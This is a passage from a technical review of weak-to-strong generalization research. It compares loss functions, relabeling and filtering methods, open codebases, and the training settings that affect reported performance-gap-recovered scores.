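On a yes-or-no question, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student exactly matches the weak label, so any advantage must come from how strongly each pushes the student before it gets there. For a student at 0.8, forward KL pushes downward by 0.35 if the weak label is 0.45 and by 0.79 if it is 0.01. Reverse KL pushes by 0.25 and 0.96, so confident weak labels have relatively more influence. Reverse KL also has little effect on students that are already confident. If the student is at 0.99 and the weak label is 0.3, the push is 0.69 with forward KL and only 0.05 with reverse KL. In this respect, reverse KL resembles the confidence loss, but without a second term or a warm-up.

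Yao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a student trained with reverse KL has an error of at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two models, with each quantity measured as a KL divergence. The assumptions include that training changes only the final layer and that some setting of that layer would solve the task perfectly. Another is that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any average of two such functions is also in the set. Xu and colleagues point out that classifiers usually violate this last assumption.

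Reverse KL won 12 out of 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models, but when Yao and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the reverse losses won only 7 of 12. Coin tosses would do at least that well 39% of the time. They suggest that Pythia supervisors are better than GPT-2 supervisors and produce less noisy labels, leaving less for the reverse losses to filter out. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation separately.

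Xu and colleagues later tested reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL without the student's entropy term. It also beat ordinary cross-entropy in 7 of 12 comparisons, including all six on HH-RLHF but only one of six on CAI-Harmless. On CAI-Harmless it did worse by 0.5 to 1.1 points with all three pairs of Qwen models. Wei Yao, Ziqiao Wang and Yong Liu co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Neither EleutherAI nor Cui and colleagues tested reverse losses. The theory has more outside support, since Abhijeet Mulgund and Chirag Pabbaraju independently proved a similar guarantee.

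### A loss that adapts to the supervisor's confidence

Reverse cross-entropy has a clear advantage when the supervisor is unsure. If a weak label is 0.51, ordinary cross-entropy trains the student to output 0.51, while reverse cross-entropy keeps pushing the output toward 1. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this advantage by shrinking all the weak labels toward 0.5 without changing which side of 0.5 they were on. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5, while accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy fell quickly.

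This uncertainty is artificial, though. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 would undo it, so the experiment doesn't show that reverse cross-entropy is better than using hard labels. Real supervisors are also more likely to be wrong when they are unsure, so pushing the student firmly toward an unreliable label could do harm.

Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two losses. Their confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE) uses reverse cross-entropy for the least confident 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the weak labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. They also tested symmetric cross-entropy, an older method for noisy labels that adds the two losses for every example.

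CACE beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons. The median gain was 0.24 points, but two much larger gains raised the mean to 0.67. Both were for Qwen-14B on HH-RLHF, which gained 3.17 points with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and 1.88 points with Qwen-7B. The 3.17-point gain may be partly due to an unlucky baseline, since the Qwen-14B student trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored 2.4 points below the smaller Qwen-7B student that had the same supervisor.

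The published scores for CACE are also the best of its four settings. An equally good method with four settings to choose from would be expected to win about 10 of the 12 comparisons, and would win all 12 about 7% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Symmetric cross-entropy, with five settings, won 10, the number expected by chance. The table gives no standard deviations, although Xu and colleagues ran at least three seeds, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller gains are real. CACE is a promising candidate for an outside test with one setting chosen in advance.

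### Whether the open models are too small

The modest results on open models don't refute OpenAI's claim about the confidence loss, which concerned much larger gaps between supervisor and student. To compare its gap with OpenAI's, EleutherAI assumed that developers increase pretraining text in proportion to parameters, so that compute grows with the square of model size. Its student has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, and so 256 times as much compute under this assumption. At OpenAI's widest gap, the student had about ten million times as much compute as the supervisor.

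None of the other open experiments above comes closer to OpenAI's gap. By the same rule, the gap is about 30 to 90 times for Cui and colleagues on SciQ, about 60 times for the widest Qwen pair of Xu and colleagues, and about 150 times for the GPT-2 models of Yao and colleagues. To match OpenAI's gap, a student would need roughly 3,200 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or about 220 billion if the supervisor were Pythia-70M. EleutherAI's rule is approximate, but no plausible correction would close a difference this large.

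The defense means the open experiments also can't confirm the jump from about 25% to nearly 80%, so that figure still rests on OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI also used a higher maximum α for its largest students, so model size may not be the only reason they benefited more.

The size of the gap also doesn't explain the differences among the open results. Cui and colleagues saw gains on SciQ with every supervisor, even though their gaps were smaller than EleutherAI's. On CosmosQA, they saw the largest gain with the largest supervisor, Pythia-1.4B, and none with the smallest, GPT-2 Large.

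A more direct check would keep the supervisor and α fixed and make the student larger. Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this, since they trained two sizes of student on labels from the smallest GPT-2 and two on labels from Qwen-1.8B, with both datasets. The benefit of the confidence loss over cross-entropy was greater for the larger student in two of the four combinations of supervisor and dataset, and smaller in the other two. But the larger students were only about twice the size of the smaller ones, and α may have varied between them, so these results are only weak evidence of what would happen across OpenAI's range.

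## Relabeling, filtering and probes

Researchers can also keep the loss unchanged and try to improve the weak labels by replacing or dropping the doubtful ones. EleutherAI tried several such methods on its 21 unsaturated datasets, and none consistently beat ordinary weak-to-strong training. Later papers report gains, sometimes with a PGR above 100%, but mostly on other tasks or with extra information about which labels to trust.

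### Retraining on the student's own labels

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Train a student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Use the student to relabel its training examples.
3. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels.

If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on those examples, its new labels contain fewer errors. A second student trained on them would do as well as the first if it imitated the first perfectly, and better if it again avoided some errors. EleutherAI ran two rounds of relabeling and found no consistent improvement over the first student. It also warns that over many rounds the student might drift toward whatever function is most natural for the strong model, whether or not that is the intended task.

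Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found that this kind of retraining made the second student less accurate than the first in all three model pairs they tested. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each supervising the next size up, and trained each student on eight datasets at once, including mathematics, science questions and robot planning. Training on a mixture of the first student's labels and the weak labels was better than training on the student's labels alone, but worse than training on only the weak labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the student's labels mostly repeat what the strong model would already have predicted.

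Retraining helped when a weak model checked each replacement. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used this procedure (they are a different group from the one behind the pilot study on safety and toxicity):

1. Split the weakly labeled data in half and train one student on each half.
2. Have each student answer the questions in the other half.
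3. Have a small model compare each new answer with the existing label and pick the better one.
4. Replace at most 15% of the labels, starting with the comparisons in which the small model is most confident.
5. Train a fresh student on the whole updated dataset, then repeat.

The data is split because a student that answers questions it trained on tends to repeat the mistakes it memorized. EleutherAI's student relabeled examples it had trained on, which may partly explain the lack of improvement. But splitting the data isn't enough by itself, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced labels without the comparison step.

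They tested the full method with Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B in four settings, covering grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries and instruction following. In every setting, the method improved the student more than direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the model itself on the same kind of comparisons. They then replaced the small model with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO.

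The best-replicated finding about relabeling is that a student's own labels don't help without some check on them. Three groups found this using different models and tasks. EleutherAI saw no consistent change, and the other two saw losses.

### Probes on the strong model's activations

EleutherAI also used probes, which classify examples using a model's activations. It recorded the activations of the pretrained Llama 3 8B at layer 16 of 32, then fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels.

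The first kind, k-nearest neighbors, finds the k training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the new example and averages their labels. EleutherAI used k = 50. If 35 of the 50 neighbors are labeled "correct" and the rest "incorrect", the prediction is 0.7.

The second kind, logistic regression, is a linear probe that converts its weighted sum of activations (plus a constant), z, to a probability:

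probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe means finding weights that make its predictions closely match the weak labels. An L2 penalty discourages large weights by growing with their squares. EleutherAI set the penalty's strength to 0.01.

Raising k or the penalty makes a probe less able to fit individual labels. Ideally, it then learns only patterns that are prominent in the strong model's representation, such as the true task, rather than the supervisor's errors. This works best if the errors are scattered. If the supervisor mislabels a cluster of similar questions, most of a question's 50 nearest neighbors share the error and the probe repeats it.

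EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- **Direct prediction:** the probe classifies the test examples, with no fine-tuned student.
- **Relabeling:** the probe predicts labels for the training examples, and the student trains on those predictions.
- **Filtering:** the student trains on the weak labels, minus the 10% that disagree most with the probe.

EleutherAI also tried filtering with TopoFilter, an older method that links similar examples into a graph, keeps the largest connected group in each class, and then removes outliers. On seven datasets, keeping only the largest groups already removed more than 10% of the data.

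All three uses did worse than ordinary training on many datasets and better on a few. Some of the PGRs were too low to fit on EleutherAI's chart. Changing k, the penalty and the layer did not reveal a clearly better setting. Probe accuracy improved on a few datasets when k went above 50, but on most it fell steadily as k increased. On the datasets where logistic regression worked, it did best with a penalty near 0.01. Middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones. These sweeps measured only probe accuracy, so they don't show whether dropping 5% or 30% of the data would have produced a better student.

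A filter of this size has a limited effect even when it works well. Suppose 200 of 1,000 weak labels are wrong and the filter removes 100 examples. If half of those are wrong, the error rate drops from 20% to 16.7%. A perfect filter would reduce it only to 11.1%. The imperfect filter also removes 50 correct labels, which may be the most useful ones because the supervisor was right where the strong model's representation pointed to a different label.

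### Filtering by agreement in mathematics

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. The supervisors were the chat models Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were the base models Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The tasks were GSM8K and MATH, which has harder, competition-level problems.

In the first stage, the supervisor writes ten solutions to each problem. The share of solutions that reach the most common answer serves as a confidence score, and the student trains only on problems above a chosen threshold. In the second stage, this student answers the discarded problems several times, and those on which it agrees with itself often enough go back into the training set. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the combined data. These are the best accuracies for each stage:

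| Models and test | Supervisor | Naive student | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Ceiling | Final PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 1.27 |

The evidence for the first stage is good on GSM8K. Llama 3 beat the naive student at all eight thresholds, by 3.0 to 5.1 points, and DeepSeek did so by 5.2 to 8.7 points. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a sampling error of a little over one point. Shi and colleagues report no repeated seeds, but chance variation in one training run can't explain all 16 improvements unless the naive students happened to score unusually low.

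On MATH, the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of 70% worked best for Llama 3, but at that threshold the DeepSeek student scored 16.4%, slightly below the naive student. Stricter filters also left easier problems. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. When Shi and colleagues kept only problems on which all ten solutions agreed, the Llama 3 student scored 22.6%, below its supervisor.

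The second stage is less reliable than the table suggests. In Shi and colleagues' full results on GSM8K, it improved performance in all 16 combinations of thresholds for Llama 3 and in 12 of 16 for DeepSeek. On MATH, it helped in 8 of 13 combinations for DeepSeek and only 4 of 15 for Llama 3. These results don't support the paper's claim that the second stage improves performance consistently across thresholds.

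The PGRs above 1 may also be inflated, because each final score is the best test-set result from 20 or more settings, while the ceiling has only one score. Llama 3 beat the ceiling by 15 problems on GSM8K and 10 on MATH. When Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, the PGR of the winning combination fell from 1.27 to 1.07. The students probably came close to the ceiling, but there is little evidence that they passed it.

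Part of the gain may come from voting rather than filtering. Each filtered label is the most common of ten answers, whereas the naive student seems to have trained on single answers. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the loosest filter (30%) produced 4.2 points of the 5.1-point gain. On MATH the same filter produced no gain, so filtering must matter there. Training a student on the most common answer to every problem would separate the two effects.

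### Choosing which labels to trust

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces weak labels only on questions that the strong model can probably answer correctly. The researchers had Qwen-14B answer school science questions from ARC, compared its answers with the true ones, and then trained it to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. On the actual task, the student trains on the strong model's own answer if this prediction is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on a smoothed weak label, which is 90% the original label and 10% an average over similar questions in the batch.

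With GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors, the method had the highest accuracy on SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and CosmosQA. It beat naive fine-tuning by 2.5 to 5.4 points and the best of six rival methods by 0.06 to 2.35 points. The paper gives no seeds or error bars.

Much of the gain seems to come from the extra training on ARC. These are the accuracies with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor:

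| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
| With ARC training, no selection | 89.98% | 82.56% | 82.27% |
| With selection, no smoothing | 90.23% | 83.11% | 83.12% |
| Full method | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |

In the second row, the student was trained on ARC to judge its own knowledge but still learned from every weak label. That produced about 60% of the total gain over the three datasets. Selecting labels added another 0.25 to 0.85 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise without repeated runs. The ARC training also used true labels, though from a different dataset, while the naive student was given none.

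The strong model's ability to predict which of its answers are correct may not carry over to distant tasks. After training on ARC, its ROC AUC for this prediction was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues used a reward model to select weak labels without outside data. They trained it to prefer answers on which supervisor and student agreed over the student's answers where the two differed. They then trained a new student on all the weak labels, followed by the selected ones. With the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%. The benefit was small when the 4-billion-parameter model supervised the 7-billion one, but the method also did better than ordinary training with students of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues do not mention repeated seeds in their description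 of the setup.

This comes closest to a direct conflict with EleutherAI, which also used disagreement with the strong model to find bad labels. One difference is that EleutherAI's students never saw the discarded examples. Zhou and colleagues found that their students did worse when they skipped the first stage and trained only on the selected labels. In another experiment, they used the true answers to remove every wrong weak label, which produced better students than leaving some in. Filtering can therefore work in principle if it is accurate enough.

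### A theoretical limit on refinement

Four of the researchers who proposed having the strong model rewrite weak answers later argued, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), that this method can't fully succeed. The paper assumes that a model first infers a hidden "concept", such as a persona, and then answers accordingly. The strong model can answer correctly under every concept but has no information about which one people want. The weak labels reveal the desired concept, but their content is unreliable.

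When the strong model rewrites the labels, it has to infer the concept from weak examples. The share of rewritten answers that follow concept k is

share of k = Σ over k′ of (desired share of k′) × (probability of inferring k when the examples show k′)

Suppose every answer should be in pirate speech, and the strong model infers this with probability 0.9. One in ten rewritten answers will be in another style. More training questions don't reduce this error rate, because the new labels contain the same proportion of errors. The paper calls this error irreducible, but by its formula the error should shrink if the prompt includes more weak examples, as long as they clearly indicate the right concept. Ordinary training on weak labels also passes on the supervisor's mistakes in content, as in the group's 2024 model.

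The paper also describes an idealized alternative that would reach the target with enough data. This method identifies the concepts in the strong model's own answers, uses the weak labels only to decide which concept people want, and takes all the content from the strong model.

Somerstep and colleagues tested a simple version of the clustering method on personas, with four small open models as supervisors and GPT-4o mini as the student. They grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak answers. Ordinary training on the weak answers reduced accuracy. Rewriting preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona, while clustering preserved accuracy and taught the persona. The test assumes that the strong model already produces a mixture of the desired persona and an undesired one, which suits the clustering method. In the group's 2024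 experiments, rewriting fell short on style with AlpacaEval but not with TruthfulQA, so the predicted error isn't always large enough to see.

They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K. It learned no mathematics from weak labels. Rewritten labels worked better, but not as well as solutions by GPT-4o. This supports the theory only weakly, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and its solutions could be better for reasons unrelated to inferring a concept.

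### Why the results differ

Differences in task explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues also tried their method on yes-or-no classification, with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, and the large gains disappeared. On SciQ, the two stages together added 0.6 points for the smaller student and 1.1 for the larger. The average change over four thresholds and both students was zero on PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 0.4 points on the justice questions from ETHICS. EleutherAI's datasets also use yes-or-no classification, so its negative results are compatible with the gains in mathematics.

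Agreement between answers is more informative in mathematics than on yes-or-no questions because a math problem has many possible wrong answers. If eight of ten solutions give 42 as the answer, it is probably right, since independent mistakes would rarely lead to the same number. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so mistaken answers always agree with each other.

The baselines differ too. EleutherAI stopped training early, used LoRA and applied the confidence loss by default, all of which may already limit how many errors a student copies. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter for two epochs. Their naive Llama 3 student recovered only 7% of the gap on GSM8K, so a filter had much more room to improve the result. GPT-3.5 learned no mathematics from weak labels, probably because it was already a chat model. The Shi and Ye teams started from base models, and their naive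 students beat their supervisors on the same test.

Tuning accounts for some of the smaller gains. EleutherAI used one main setting for all its datasets, while Shi and colleagues report the best threshold for each task and say that choosing it automatically is an open problem. Even the naive baseline varies between groups. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and Shi and colleagues both used a Qwen-1.8B model with 83.8% accuracy to supervise Qwen-14B on SciQ with OpenAI's default settings. Their naive students scored 88.1% and 88.6%, a difference about as large as some of the improvements claimed for classification.

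None of the papers reporting gains tests another's method, so the only evidence for each gain comes from the group that reported it. The first stage of Shi and colleagues' method on GSM8K is the best candidate for an outside replication, because it worked with both model families at every threshold they tried.

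## Open code and the settings that change the result

OpenAI, EleutherAI and Anthropic have each published code for weak-to-strong experiments. Their default settings differ on when to stop training, which parameters to change and how to score the student. These choices can affect results as much as a new method does. In the original experiments, changing only the stopping point moved median PGR by up to 15 points.

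### What a run does in each codebase

OpenAI's repository, weak-to-strong, covers yes-or-no questions. The user picks a dataset and two models, one small and one large, from the GPT-2 and Qwen families. The script splits the data, trains the supervisor, student and ceiling models as in the original experiment, and measures their accuracy on a test set. The available losses are cross-entropy, the confidence loss and the product loss.

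The repository has result plots for five datasets: SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which were among the original 22, and Amazon product reviews and Anthropic's preference data, which were not. A separate folder holds the image experiment with AlexNet. OpenAI promises results like the paper's only with large size gaps and multiple seeds, so seeing no effect in one run with two neighboring GPT-2 sizes does not contradict the paper.

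EleutherAI's repository, w2s, is partly based on OpenAI's. A single command that names a dataset trains the supervisor, student and ceiling models, and options add the other losses, the relabeling rounds and the probes. LoRA is on by default, and EleutherAI has done little testing with it off. The code saves accuracy as well as ROC AUC, so anyone who reruns it can calculate PGR from accuracy, as OpenAI did.

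To save time, w2s stores the supervisor's predictions and the supervisor and ceiling scores in a shared folder and reuses them. This helps when comparing losses, because every student gets the same weak labels. But repeated runs of the student also share one supervisor, so their spread leaves out the variation between supervisors. A user who changes the supervisor but forgets to change the folder may train the student on the old supervisor's labels.

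The newest of the three is automated-w2s-research, a sandbox that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Wen and colleagues built it for AI agents that search for better training methods, but people can use it too. The supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base. They chose this pair because the gap between them is large, the supervisor does better than chance, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

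The sandbox has three tasks: picking the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task has one training set for the supervisor, another for the student, and two test sets. One test set resembles the training data and the other is different or harder. The code comes with five baselines:

- naive training on the weak labels
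- training only on the labels the supervisor is confident about
- training that starts from the strong model's own untrained predictions
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge
- prompting the strong model with no training at all

A remote server holds the true labels for the student's training data and the tests. Users submit predictions and get back a PGR. This stops them from training on the true labels, but Wen and colleagues allow unlimited submissions, so users can still use the labels to choose between models. A user who submits predictions from twenty saved versions of a student and keeps the version with the highest PGR has in effect used the test labels to decide when to stop training.

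*Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, an online summary of the sandbox, is the source for its use of LoRA in this comparison:

| | OpenAI | EleutherAI | Anthropic sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default models | GPT-2 and Qwen, several sizes | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Tasks | Yes-or-no questions, plus images | 25 yes-or-no datasets | Chat preferences, math and code |
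| Parameters trained | All | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA |
| Stopping rule | Fixed number of epochs | Best ROC AUC on weak labels | Each method sets its own |
| Metric | Accuracy | ROC AUC, with accuracy also saved | PGR from the server |
| Seeds | User's choice; OpenAI mentions several | No repeats reported | Baselines reported with standard errors |
| Who holds the true labels | The user | The user | The server |

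### When to stop training

Even within the original paper, the training settings depended on the task. Burns and colleagues used these:

| Task | Epochs | Batch size | Early stopping | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2 | 32 | By accuracy on weak labels | Soft |
| Chess | 5 | 32 | None | Hard (the supervisor's top move) |
| Reward modeling | 1 | 220 | None | Soft |

The low PGRs on chess and reward modeling may therefore be due to the settings as well as the tasks. The chess students trained on their weak labels for five epochs without early stopping, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

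The 15-point gain on the language tasks came from using true labels to decide when to stop training. Using weak labels instead gained only about 5 points, because a student that is learning its supervisor's errors keeps getting better at predicting the weak labels while its true accuracy falls.

Some of the 15 points may come from noise. Burns and colleagues point out that noisy evaluations may make their best scores slightly too high. Suppose ten saved versions of a student are equally good, but their measured accuracies vary independently by one point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average, which adds 0.15 to PGR if the gap is 10 points. The real bias should be much smaller, because all the versions answer the same test questions and so their errors are correlated. The accuracy curves also show a steady decline for large gaps, which noise wouldn't produce.

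On reward modeling, using true labels to decide when to stop training, combined with extra training on the conversation text, raised PGR from about 10% to 30–40%. The poor result on that task was therefore partly due to how OpenAI trained the student, although nobody could use this stopping rule in practice.

The right stopping point also depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues trained students on synthetic labels of equal accuracy. Students often kept improving throughout training when the label errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. A fixed number of epochs could therefore be too many for one supervisor and too few for another that is equally accurate.

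These effects make it hard to compare methods across papers. If a new method stops training earlier than the naive baseline, it may score higher for that reason alone. The comparison is fair only if both students use the same stopping rule, or if the paper shows their accuracy throughout training.

### Epochs and learning rate

The number of updates is more useful to report than the number of epochs, because the length of an epoch depends on the size of the dataset and students can start to lose accuracy within the first one. OpenAI's chess students trained on 50,000 puzzles for five epochs in batches of 32, which is about 7,800 updates. A language student trained on 10,000 examples for two epochs at the same batch size would get 625 updates.

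The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. EleutherAI used 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student, but gives no results for other rates. Halving a student's learning rate has roughly the same effect as stopping training earlier, since both keep the student closer to its pretrained state. A learning rate that looks good for weak-to-strong training may look good only because training ends before the student learns to copy the supervisor's errors.

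The same learning rate may not suit the ceiling, which is trained on correct labels and can benefit from more training. Suppose the supervisor scores 75%, the student 85% and a well-trained ceiling 90%. PGR is then 0.67. If poor settings lower the ceiling to 87%, PGR rises to 0.83 even though the student is no better. EleutherAI's stopping rule could have caused the same problem. EleutherAI writes that "strong models" stopped training according to weak labels, and if these included the ceiling, its training may have stopped at the wrong time.

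Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the language datasets. This protects the GPT-4 results from over-tuning, but the settings may not have been the best for GPT-4, so its naive baseline could be too low.

### Soft and hard labels

A soft label records how sure the supervisor was. If a student gives an answer a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient pushes that answer's logit upward with a strength of 0.05 for a soft label of 0.55 and 0.45 for a soft label of 0.95. Rounding both labels to 1 makes the strength 0.5 in both cases, so a near-guess influences the student as much as a confident judgment.

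Soft labels should help when the supervisor's confidence is informative, and in OpenAI's experiments it usually was. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, which means that answers with a probability of 0.55 were correct about 55% of the time. But soft labels also show the student more about how the supervisor behaves, which could make its errors easier to imitate.

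The original experiments don't show which effect is larger, because each task used only one kind of label. In a related test, adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate in the end. This suggests that making the supervisor harder to imitate isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

### How much data the student gets

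More data nearly always helps in ordinary supervised learning, but it can hurt in weak-to-strong training because it gives the student more examples from which to learn the supervisor's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues argue that with infinite data, naive training should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

That argument assumes that the errors follow a pattern the student can learn. If they are random, more data helps. Suppose some questions are so similar that the student gives them all the same answer, and the supervisor labels each one correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the student goes with the majority label, it is right 70% of the time with one label, 84% with five and 98% with 25. But if a misconception makes the supervisor get the whole group wrong, 25 labels only make the student more confident in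 the wrong answer.

Burns and colleagues tested both cases, and a mixture of the two, in a synthetic experiment on SciQ. They trained linear probes on a medium-sized OpenAI model's internal representation of the questions. The supervisors' probes had access to only some of the features, while the student's had access to all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and the student on 13,000 hard labels.

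With these labels, the student did little better than its supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the student did much better than the labels. The test that mixed both kinds of error used a supervisor that saw 300 features, with some of its labels flipped at random. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

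Real weak labels contain both kinds of error, so the effect of more data depends on the proportion of each. This is one reason to be careful when comparing studies that used different amounts of data. Cui and colleagues gave each student 5,000 examples on SciQ, while OpenAI gave its chess students 50,000, and neither result shows what would happen with ten times as many examples or a tenth as many.

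Burns and colleagues also tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%, on both language tasks and chess. At that point, the cleaner labels apparently no longer made up for the lost examples. Most supervisors in the open replications are at least that accurate, so a simple confidence filter is of little use there.

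### Full fine-tuning, LoRA or a probe

OpenAI's early tests don't support the idea that LoRA makes a supervisor's errors harder to copy. Burns and colleagues found no improvement over full fine-tuning at any rank they tried. They also found no significant benefit from several other ways of restraining the student:

- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters small
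- averaging the student's parameters over the course of training
- training a linear probe first and the rest of the model afterward

They didn't tune these methods carefully, and they note that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels. The methods could matter more for a student that copies errors easily. EleutherAI's use of LoRA probably isn't why its students beat their supervisors, since Cui and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained every parameter.

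A linear probe is the most restricted kind of student, because it leaves the pretrained model unchanged. Burns and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with probes as both supervisors and students, and found a pattern similar to the one with fine-tuning. Probes are much faster to train, so the team also used them to try out new ideas. The confidence loss, bootstrapping and the entropy penalty all showed early promise on probes, but the entropy penalty later gave disappointing results, so a method that works on probes still needs to be tested in the larger experiment.

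They also used probes to look at what weak labels do to the strong model. These are average accuracies on a subset of the language datasets:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the distance between the other two scores. Although some of those labels were wrong, the fine-tuning changed the model's representation so that the correct answers were easier to read from it. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naive student's own answers, so some of the student's remaining errors seem to arise in the last step, when it turns its representation into an answer. The probe needs true labels, so this isn't a weak-to-strong method, but the result suggests that a better way of reading the answers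 could help.

### What the student could do before training

A high PGR can give weak labels credit for what the strong model could already do. On the multiple-choice questions in *Trust Functions*, OLMo2-13B had a PGR of 0.83 after training, but its untrained score would already have given it 0.81. A simple check is to report a second ratio next to PGR:

(student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

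For OLMo2-13B, this ratio is only 0.12. The problem doesn't arise in every study. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the untrained students scored below their supervisors, averaging 75.1%.

Burns and colleagues made this comparison on seven of their language datasets, including SciQ and CosmosQA. For zero-shot prompting, they gave the model only an instruction, such as to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and 0 if it isn't. For few-shot prompting, they added five labeled examples, still without any training.

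Both kinds of prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest models. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five examples with true labels was competitive with fine-tuning them on the full set of true labels. The authors conclude that the knowledge needed for many of these tasks is fairly easy to bring out of the largest models.

The experiment doesn't allow true labels, so Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five weak labels. These did worse than prompts with true labels. With small students, they also did much worse than naive fine-tuning, but with the largest students they did as well or better. If five weak labels work as well as thousands, the largest models can't be learning much from the labels beyond what the task is. That fits the explanation Burns and colleagues give for weak-to-strong generalization. It also means that the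 high PGRs of the largest students are weak evidence for fine-tuning as a method. The confidence loss is a partial exception, since students trained with it generally still beat the prompts.

On chess, some large models trained on the labels of much weaker supervisors scored lower than they had zero-shot. Somerstep and colleagues later found the same kind of loss in chat models.

The untrained score also depends on the prompt. A model may know the answers but fail to give them in the required form, as probably happened in *Trust Functions*, where untrained students scored zero on chess. The measured gain from weak labels then includes learning the format. Wen and colleagues used a prompt for their zero-shot baseline that Anthropic had already optimized for its own base models, which should reduce this problem. Few-shot prompts can also teach the format, though *Weak-to-Strong Generalization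 and PGR Metric* describes them as less effective on models as small as the sandbox's student. A careful study would report the best of several prompts, chosen without the test labels.

### Whether pretraining leaked the tasks

The strong model may do well without training because the task was already in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues raise this objection to their own work and call it pretraining leakage. For example, people have written a lot about simple science, so questions like those in SciQ are very likely to be in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, because no human has it, and this could make it much harder to bring out with weak labels.

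Leakage can raise PGR even when it also raises the ceiling. Suppose that without leakage the supervisor scores 70%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, for a PGR of 0.33. Now suppose the strong model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and always gets them right. The supervisor still scores 70%, but the student's score rises to 80% and the ceiling to 88%. PGR rises to 0.56, though the student has learned nothing more from its supervisor.

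Burns and colleagues suspect, but had not yet tested, that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts work best when the model has seen similar text. If so, the strong prompting results overstate how easy the problem will be for future models, and the fine-tuning results are the better guide.

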